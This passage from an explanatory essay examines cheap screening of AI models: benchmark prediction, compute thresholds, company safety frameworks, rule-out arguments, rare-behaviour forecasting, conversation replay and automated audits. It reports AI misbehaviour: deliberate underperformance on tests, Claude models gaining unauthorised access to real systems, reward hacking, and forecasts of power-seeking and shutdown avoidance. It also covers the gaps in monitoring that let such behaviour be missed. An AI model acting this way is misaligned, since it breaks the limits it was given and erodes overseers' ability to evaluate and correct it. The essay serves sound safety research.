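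When the new models were stronger, the regression's error was about three times the plain average's. Its weights came from weaker models, which may almost never have solved the hardest questions and so provided little evidence of what a correct answer to one implies. Even with 200 questions, the regression was off by 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. Of the ten alternatives to the plain average, only the bias-corrected estimator did better on average with these stronger models.

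That estimator also uses a regression, but only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. It looks at which questions the other models got right and uses this to predict how the new model would do on every question. The published formula simplifies to:

estimate = average score on the sample + (average prediction for the whole benchmark − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a new model answers 80% of the 50 questions correctly. The predictions average 70% for those questions and 64% for the whole benchmark, so the sample is probably about 6 points easier than the whole benchmark. The estimated score is therefore 80 − 6 = 74%. The predictions are 10 points too low on the sample. If they are also 10 points too low on the rest of the benchmark, the error cancels in the subtraction, as the formula's shared error did for the two ketones.

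If the predictions are the same for every question, and therefore useless, the correction is zero and the result is the sample average. The regression in the earlier rows has no protection against useless predictions, because it replaces the sample average with its prediction.

The correction can remove at most a share of the variance about equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers. At a correlation of 0.5, it removes about a quarter of the variance, which lowers the typical error by 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured an average reduction of 12.6% for stronger models and 30.4% for similar ones. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was only 2.3%.

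They argue that benchmark prediction fails where people need it most, since the usual reason to run a benchmark is to find out whether a new model is better than the old ones. They also say that a plain sample of twice the size beats all the other methods, even among similar models. Their averages only partly support this, since the regression's error was 2.9 points with 50 questions and the plain average's was 3.3 with 100. But the extra 50 questions remove the risk of a 13-point error, so they seem well worth running when nobody knows how good the new model is.

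### Do better questions solve the problem?

Three later papers improve on the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, but none overturns the finding about stronger models.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose questions that are closely related to the overall score but not to each other, which favours questions of medium difficulty. Their regression can also give extra weight to particular pairs of correct answers. On benchmarks marked right or wrong, the method beat competing methods when it had full results from at least 30 models, so choosing questions carefully can help more than the 2025 results suggested.

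However, the method tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models that are much better or worse than the known ones, because such models may answer all of the chosen questions correctly or none of them. In their tests on models stronger than the known ones, the bias-corrected approach did best. A screen that used their method would therefore tend to underrate an outstanding new model, which is the most important kind of candidate to keep.

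The second paper, *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), examines why random samples sometimes give very bad estimates. It points out that language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an easy sample raises all their scores together. If the models' answers have an average correlation of 0.3, the error they share is at least 55% as large as a single model's sampling error, however many models there are. Like the errors shared by a chemical family, this shared error matters much more for a fixed cut-off than for a ranking.

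Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, runs a few cheap models on a pool of questions, draws many random samples from the pool, and keeps the sample on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Each new model answers only the questions in that sample, and its plain average on them is the estimate. Over a range of sample sizes, this lowered the average error from 3.5 to 2.9 points on 44 text benchmarks and from 6.1 to 5.4 on ten benchmarks for AI agents. They also report an average error 21.8% lower than that of competing methods when the new models differed from the known ones in score, family or release date. This fits the 2025 results, since BestRand relies on the new model's own answers and uses other models only to choose the questions.

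*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of models' answers as well as their scores. Its method treats two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same question. With one question from each of 18 tasks, the method had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the plain average. With eight questions per task, the plain average had the lower error, 9.2 points against 10.9, but combining the two kinds of information reduced the error to 7.3.

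The stored answers can also help predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has never run. Adding them to matrix completion reduced its error by up to 28%. But the mathematical guarantee for the method assumes that new models come from the same population as the known ones, so it doesn't cover a new model that is better than all of them.

### Which decisions can rely on a predicted score?

Predictions are most useful during development, when a team compares many versions of a model that are similar to each other and to earlier models. A wrong prediction can delay a discovery, but it does little lasting damage if the team runs the full set of benchmarks before release. The team can also use predictions to choose which benchmarks to run first, since changing the order doesn't exclude anything.

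Suppose a company will consider only models that score at least 70% on a programming benchmark, and it drops a model with a predicted score of 60%. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve that matches BenchPress's 90% interval, the model has about an 11% chance of reaching 70%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of running the benchmark and the value of another suitable model. With a predicted score of 40%, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000 on the same assumption, but the errors have fat tails, so the true chance is higher.

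A predicted score shouldn't be used to decide which of two leading models is better, or whether a new model has overtaken the old ones. On a large benchmark, testing a random sample of the questions is often a cheap alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 random questions, less than 1% of MMLU-Pro, gave an average error of about 3 points even for models stronger than the known ones. A mathematics contest with 30 problems is too short for such a sample to save anything, so a developer who needs that score should run all of them.

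Routinely skipping benchmarks would also make later predictions worse. BenchPress needs recent models in its table, and its errors on new models were larger when the researchers trained it on only the oldest third of models. If developers stopped running benchmarks whose scores looked predictable, the table would gradually go out of date and nobody would see the errors growing. Running a random selection of the skipped benchmarks would add new scores to the table and also serve as an audit of rejects.

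## Can a cheap estimate clear a model as not dangerous?

A quick estimate is enough to clear a model that is far weaker than models that are already widely used without serious harm. It isn't enough for a model stronger than every one before it, because quick tests of such a model can rarely rule out a danger, though they may reveal one.

The costly test here is a full safety assessment, in which specialists spend weeks finding out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. A false rejection means that a dangerous model skips this assessment and goes into use.

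### Training compute as a first filter

The earliest estimate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A developer can work it out before training starts. For most language models it is roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

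The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US presidential order also used 10²⁶ as a threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

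OpenAI relies on these legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU law, but not in its main safety framework.

In 2024 the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. The amount of compute is also available early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then to use evaluations, not compute alone, to decide which safeguards those models need.

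This handles false acceptances well. If the filter flags a harmless model, the evaluation will probably clear it, and only some work is wasted. But a dangerous model below the threshold won't be evaluated unless the Commission happens to notice it.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in the same year that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support thresholds of this kind. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, from 2024, which outperforms Falcon 180B, from 2023. By the formula above, training Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute.

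The link has weakened further since then, partly because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a distilled model with 7 billion parameters that solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training it took less than a tenth of the computing set as the EU threshold. The Act also counts the computing used to produce the large model's answers, but DeepSeek needed only 800,000 answers, which adds very little to the total. The small model was much worse than GPT-4o at most other things, but a single ability can be enough to make a model dangerous.

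The other change is that models now do far more computation when they answer a question. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems in the same contest with one attempt per problem. With the same training compute, it solved 83% when the most common of 64 answers to each problem counted, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

Large differences in training compute still help predict which models are dangerous. A model trained with a few ten-thousandths of the EU threshold, about as much compute as GPT-2 used in 2019, is very unlikely to be dangerous. But within a factor of ten of the threshold, where most of the difficult decisions are, compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous.

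### What the companies check first

AI companies also screen their own models, because they produce many versions of each and can't give every version weeks of expert attention.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests of abilities related to the dangerous ones. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a danger threshold. Experts also carry out slower "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and tests by outside specialists. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and can either conclude that the model is below every threshold, which ends the inquiry, or ask for more tests. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*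 that the company was rewriting this framework, but OpenAI still used it to classify a new model in September.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, though it can make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it starts with a simpler check of the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run light versions of its danger tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

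For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold. This is a guard band in time, meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts look more closely. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. Raising it is sensible if it was too cautious, but also makes the next alarm less likely.

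Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to have a numerical trigger. From October 2024, a model needed a full assessment if its "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) was at least four times that of the last model assessed. It also needed one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. A model below both limits needed no further testing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also promised to pause if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards.

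The company replaced this system in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not define "significantly more capable" numerically.

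| Framework | What the first stage measures | What ends the inquiry | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests of related abilities | A finding that no danger threshold has been reached | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google, later versions of a model | Origin, size, general benchmarks, sometimes light danger tests | No material change that undermines the last assessment | An internal "governance function" that the framework doesn't name |
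| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Effective compute and time since the last assessment | Less than a fourfold increase and less than six months of improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic now | Whether the model is significantly more capable or risky | A judgement that it isn't | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Google's check on later versions relies partly on general benchmarks, but safety scores may be unusually hard to infer from other scores. The check also leaves much to the company's discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

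A wrong answer at Anthropic's first stage usually delays a model's coverage in a Risk Report rather than preventing it, because the next report has to cover every publicly released model. The public may be using the model for months in the meantime. The mistake can last longer for models that only Anthropic's staff use. A Risk Report has to include those only if the company decides they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, or if it uses them for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

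### If a model fails the easy task

When a company clears a model on the basis of quick tests, it usually relies on a *rule-out argument*. Suppose the danger is that the model could break into a corporate network without help. To do this, it would have to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it and move through the network unnoticed. Testers can check in an afternoon, without harming anyone, whether the model can exploit a known weakness in a small practice program. If it can't, it presumably can't carry out the whole attack.

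Failing an easy test shows that a model cannot do the dangerous task, provided that every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the easy one, and that the model would have passed the easy test if it could.

Which tasks people find harder is a poor guide to the first condition. In 2024 leading models could write working programs but often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Anyone using letter-counting as the easy task would have concluded that those models couldn't program. The argument is much safer when the easy task is a necessary step in the dangerous one. Even then, a person or another program might do that step. For example, a model that can't operate laboratory equipment could still help someone who can.

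The second condition often fails because testers don't draw out everything a model can do. In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests, including one on buffer overflows, a common kind of software weakness. The best models scored about 0.05 out of 1, and the researchers thought such models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state. Two months later, Google's Project Zero gave models of the same generation a debugger, a way to browse the code, room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score rose to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder test of memory errors. A company that had used the first results to rule out this ability would have been wrong within two months, without anyone training a new model.

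Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a model's success rate. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that an open model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each, but 56% with 250. Repetition helps most when a program can check which attempt worked, and attackers often have such a check, since a break-in either succeeds or fails. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, a tester who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, but an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

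Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of this kind in 2023, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They estimated that most helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Both figures exceed the fourfold increase that Anthropic's former trigger allowed, which is presumably why the company added the six-month limit.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but clearing a model also requires an argument about how much higher its true ability might be. A model might also recognise the test and underperform deliberately.

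### Running out of tasks that models fail

The rule-out argument needs a task that the model fails, and such tasks are becoming scarce. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to seek a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

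METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, the results fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic had shared a little further evidence. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR was extrapolating, with support from the weaknesses it had observed, and had not ruled the capability out. METR's next survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from November, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

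OpenAI had a similar experience with a model called Astra. After a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then ran more tests and concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the critical threshold (*Path to Astra*). Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

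A company that cleared every model not yet proved dangerous would have cleared Astra in early August. OpenAI treated the uncertainty as a reason to keep testing, and the quick evaluations worked as a screen. One case can't show how often such evaluations miss a dangerous model, because a wrongly cleared model would not have been tested further.

### How small does the probability have to be?

The cost-benefit rule also applies to a safety assessment, with the harm it prevents as the value of a success. Suppose a full evaluation costs $100,000, and releasing a dangerous model without one would cause $10 billion of harm. Skipping the evaluation is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below:

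100,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

This assumes that the evaluation always detects the danger and that the company then prevents the harm. If the evaluation detects only half of the dangerous models, it is worth half as much, and the limit rises to 1 in 50,000.

Delay can cost far more than the evaluation itself. If the evaluation holds up a release for two weeks and each day costs the company $1 million, the total cost is $14.1 million and the limit is about 1 in 700. People can reasonably disagree about how to value that delay. But the company bears most of the cost of delay, while other people would bear most of the $10 billion, so a company that counts only its own losses will skip too many evaluations.

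It is practically impossible to show by counting alone that the probability of a model being dangerous is below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 similar models, all fully evaluated and none dangerous. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If full evaluations had cleared 30 of them, the upper limit on the probability would still be almost 10%, nearly ten thousand times too high. New models also tend to be more capable than old ones, so even a much longer record with no dangerous models would be reassuring only about models similar to those already evaluated.

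A company can collect more cases by counting what its models do rather than the models themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agent missed some. A fourth incident turned up among the missed transcripts in August.

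Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The 481 million transcripts are not independent tests of the same danger, so their number can't be compared directly with the much smaller 300,000 in the calculation. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, whose tests were connected to the open internet by mistake. Claude probably had no such opportunity in most of the other transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence of high recall, since a search that caught only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

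### When a wide margin can replace a count

The better reason to trust that search is that a model can hardly break into a system over the internet without using the system's address, so a scan for addresses should catch nearly every attempt if the transcripts are complete. Knowing how something works can support a conclusion that would otherwise require an enormous number of cases.

Engineers routinely rely on estimates to approve new pressure vessels, without bursting large numbers of them first. The main American design code generally limits the stress in the steel to less than a third of what would break it. This works because engineers understand what makes steel break, and their uncertainty about its strength is small compared with the margin.

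The same reasoning can work for a model's abilities. Suppose the error in a test of a dangerous ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 22 points below the dangerous level then has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being at or above that level (ignoring what we knew before the test). It would take 300,000 clean cases to give the same assurance as this one evaluation.

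But this calculation assumes that the test worked. Suppose one evaluation in 1,000 fails badly, perhaps because a software fault stops the model from using its tools, and one in ten of the affected models is dangerous. Then about 1 evaluation in 10,000 clears a dangerous model, which is ten times the limit in the example. A wider margin does not reduce this risk, because the scores from the failed evaluations are meaningless. Adding a second test that would not fail for the same reason is much more effective.

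The margin also has to cover whatever people may add after the test, such as better prompts or tools. It is wide enough for a model from 2019 that can't write a short working program, because no realistic prompt or tool would turn that model into a skilled attacker, and several very different tests would show the same weakness. A full assessment isn't needed to conclude that the model can't automate a cyberattack. Extensive retraining could change that conclusion, but the result would in effect be a new model that needs its own estimate.

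Nobody has a theory of frontier AI comparable to engineers' knowledge of steel. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue frontier reinforcement learning, ideally as *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

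Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. If she is right, neither a count nor a margin can justify a risk estimate like 1 in 100,000 for the newest models.

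### What a full assessment could establish

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives an idea of how much even a long assessment can establish. In the report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It then argues that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the resulting harm. It acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

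In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

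The reassurance therefore depends largely on what the models can't yet do, and it will weaken as they improve. The doubt about detection is just as serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment gives a low-risk result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A low-risk result then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 7.6%.

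Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outside reader would probably have been too reassured.

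METR had much better access for a second review in November, which examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but the threshold is much less useful if experts can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

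According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain even with more data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the evidence that led to METR's conclusion about the risk.

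## Can cheap tests rule out a behaviour in a model?

Cheap tests can show that a behaviour is uncommon, but they can't rule it out in a model that people will use billions of times. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about three in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 cases. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion trials in which the behaviour never appears.

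The candidate is a suspected behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping someone make a weapon. The costly test is an investigation in which people read transcripts, design new scenarios and examine the model's internals. A false rejection occurs when the cheap test finds no sign of a behaviour and nobody investigates further, but the model does show the behaviour in use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

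A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. A test that samples one answer per prompt will usually record only a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is one specific harmful answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token of that answer, even if it would appear only once in a million tries.

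Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a small test and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, which is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but doesn't guarantee one.

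Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
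| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict 90,000.

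Some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of these errors matter little, since a forecast of one in a trillion instead of one in a billion probably wouldn't change anyone's decision.

Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones in a safety screen. They made up 34% of forecasts from the line through the top ten scores, and 72% from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. When predicting how many prompts would exceed a chosen probability, the bell curve was typically off by a factor of about 2,000 to 11,000, compared with 6 or 7 for the line, so the typical prompt is evidently a poor guide to the worst ones.

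Even if no single prompt is very dangerous, small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found some cases in their data where the total risk was high even though every prompt had a low probability.

They also tried forecasting whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For this they varied the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it. On questions where no tested system prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The questions were multiple choice, so the results may not match what a model would do when it can act.

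The largest limitation is that the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source. Real users change their prompts when the first ones fail, and they find new uses for a model. The line would also miss a behaviour that depends on a special trigger, such as a code phrase, if none of the tested prompts came close to it. No test covered more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold one.

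### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

A second group of methods looks for the inputs or internal states that could lead to a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. They specified the exact probability of each possible input, then estimated how often a small model would give a particular token as its most likely output.

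One of their approaches, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more often they appear in the search than in ordinary use. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case.

The other approach uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an output. The best-known version splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial cases. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

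Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found serious weaknesses in both importance sampling and recombining activations. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and estimates zero, which a safety team could mistake for evidence that the behaviour is absent. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats the two parts it recombines as independent when they may not be.

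Their own method breaks one very rare event into several more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It copies the survivors, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a stricter requirement. If a tenth of the population passes each of six stages, the estimate is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000,000

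Each stage only has to measure a one-in-ten event, which takes a small sample. But the slight changes have to keep the activations realistic, and the method checks this against a fitted approximation of normal activations. If that approximation is poor, the estimate can be wrong at every stage.

Parulekar and Liu tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, on models with one, two and four layers. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better, because its errors tended to be overestimates. A developer who wants to avoid false rejections might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is more biased.

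These experiments are a long way from ruling out deception in a frontier model, which has far more layers. Deception also isn't a single token, and nobody can specify exactly how often a billion users will send each possible prompt.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI gets realistic prompts in a more practical way, by reusing what people asked the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can see how accurate their forecast was.

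The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about which tools the model had used. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Much of that agreement arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. Predicting change is a harder test. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. A standard set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

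Replay did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than assuming the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. A forecast is of little use to a developer when the rate hasn't changed, but the developer can't know in advance which rates will change.

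The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. At the actual rate, a billion replies would include 352,000 cases, rather than the 17,000 forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after the release. The prompts were now the ones the model had actually received, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that responded differently. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could greatly improve the method.

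The replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. An automated search of them would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. For new behaviours in GPT-5.4, the researchers set the detection threshold at about 0.003% of conversations. The search could miss a rarer behaviour that still occurs up to 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

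The main experiments left out business customers, programming tools, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. Those exclusions probably remove many of the situations where a model could do the most damage. A separate experiment used simulated tools to replay work by AI agents inside OpenAI, and its results were promising.

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection, and their forecasts were weaker but still informative. OpenAI had expected forecasting from WildChat to be difficult because the collection is several years old and people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive ones.

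### Automated audits before human investigation

An automated audit searches more actively for misbehaviour. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, one AI model, the auditor, plays the users and the tools in a conversation with the model under test. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript for misbehaviour such as deception or flattery. A researcher can check a hunch about a model with only minutes of work. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

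Petri explores broadly, and people can then investigate what it finds. A related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs, starting from a written description of it. One model works out what to look for and invents scenarios, another acts them out with the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

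Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of 11 judges with their own on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. The 0.86 may also be slightly too high, because Opus was the best of 11 judges and the researchers had refined the instructions using mistakes that the Claude models made. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which is useful for a screen that needs to separate clear cases.

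They also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviours they had planted. They gave a model secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, then compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Bloom had therefore measured the behaviour correctly, but a developer who compares a new model only with an old one won't notice a fault that both models share.

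Finding nine out of ten behaviours doesn't establish a recall of 90% for the behaviours that developers worry about most. A model instructed to behave oddly probably does so often. But if a behaviour occurs in only 1% of conversations, there is about a 60% chance that the 50 conversations used in each test won't include it.

The result also depends heavily on the auditor. In one case, the altered model was supposed to become peppier as the conversation went on. Its average score was about 6 points higher than the ordinary model's with most auditors, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. A team that used GPT-5 as its only auditor might well have cleared the model. Using several auditors from different companies would help, provided they don't all miss the same things.

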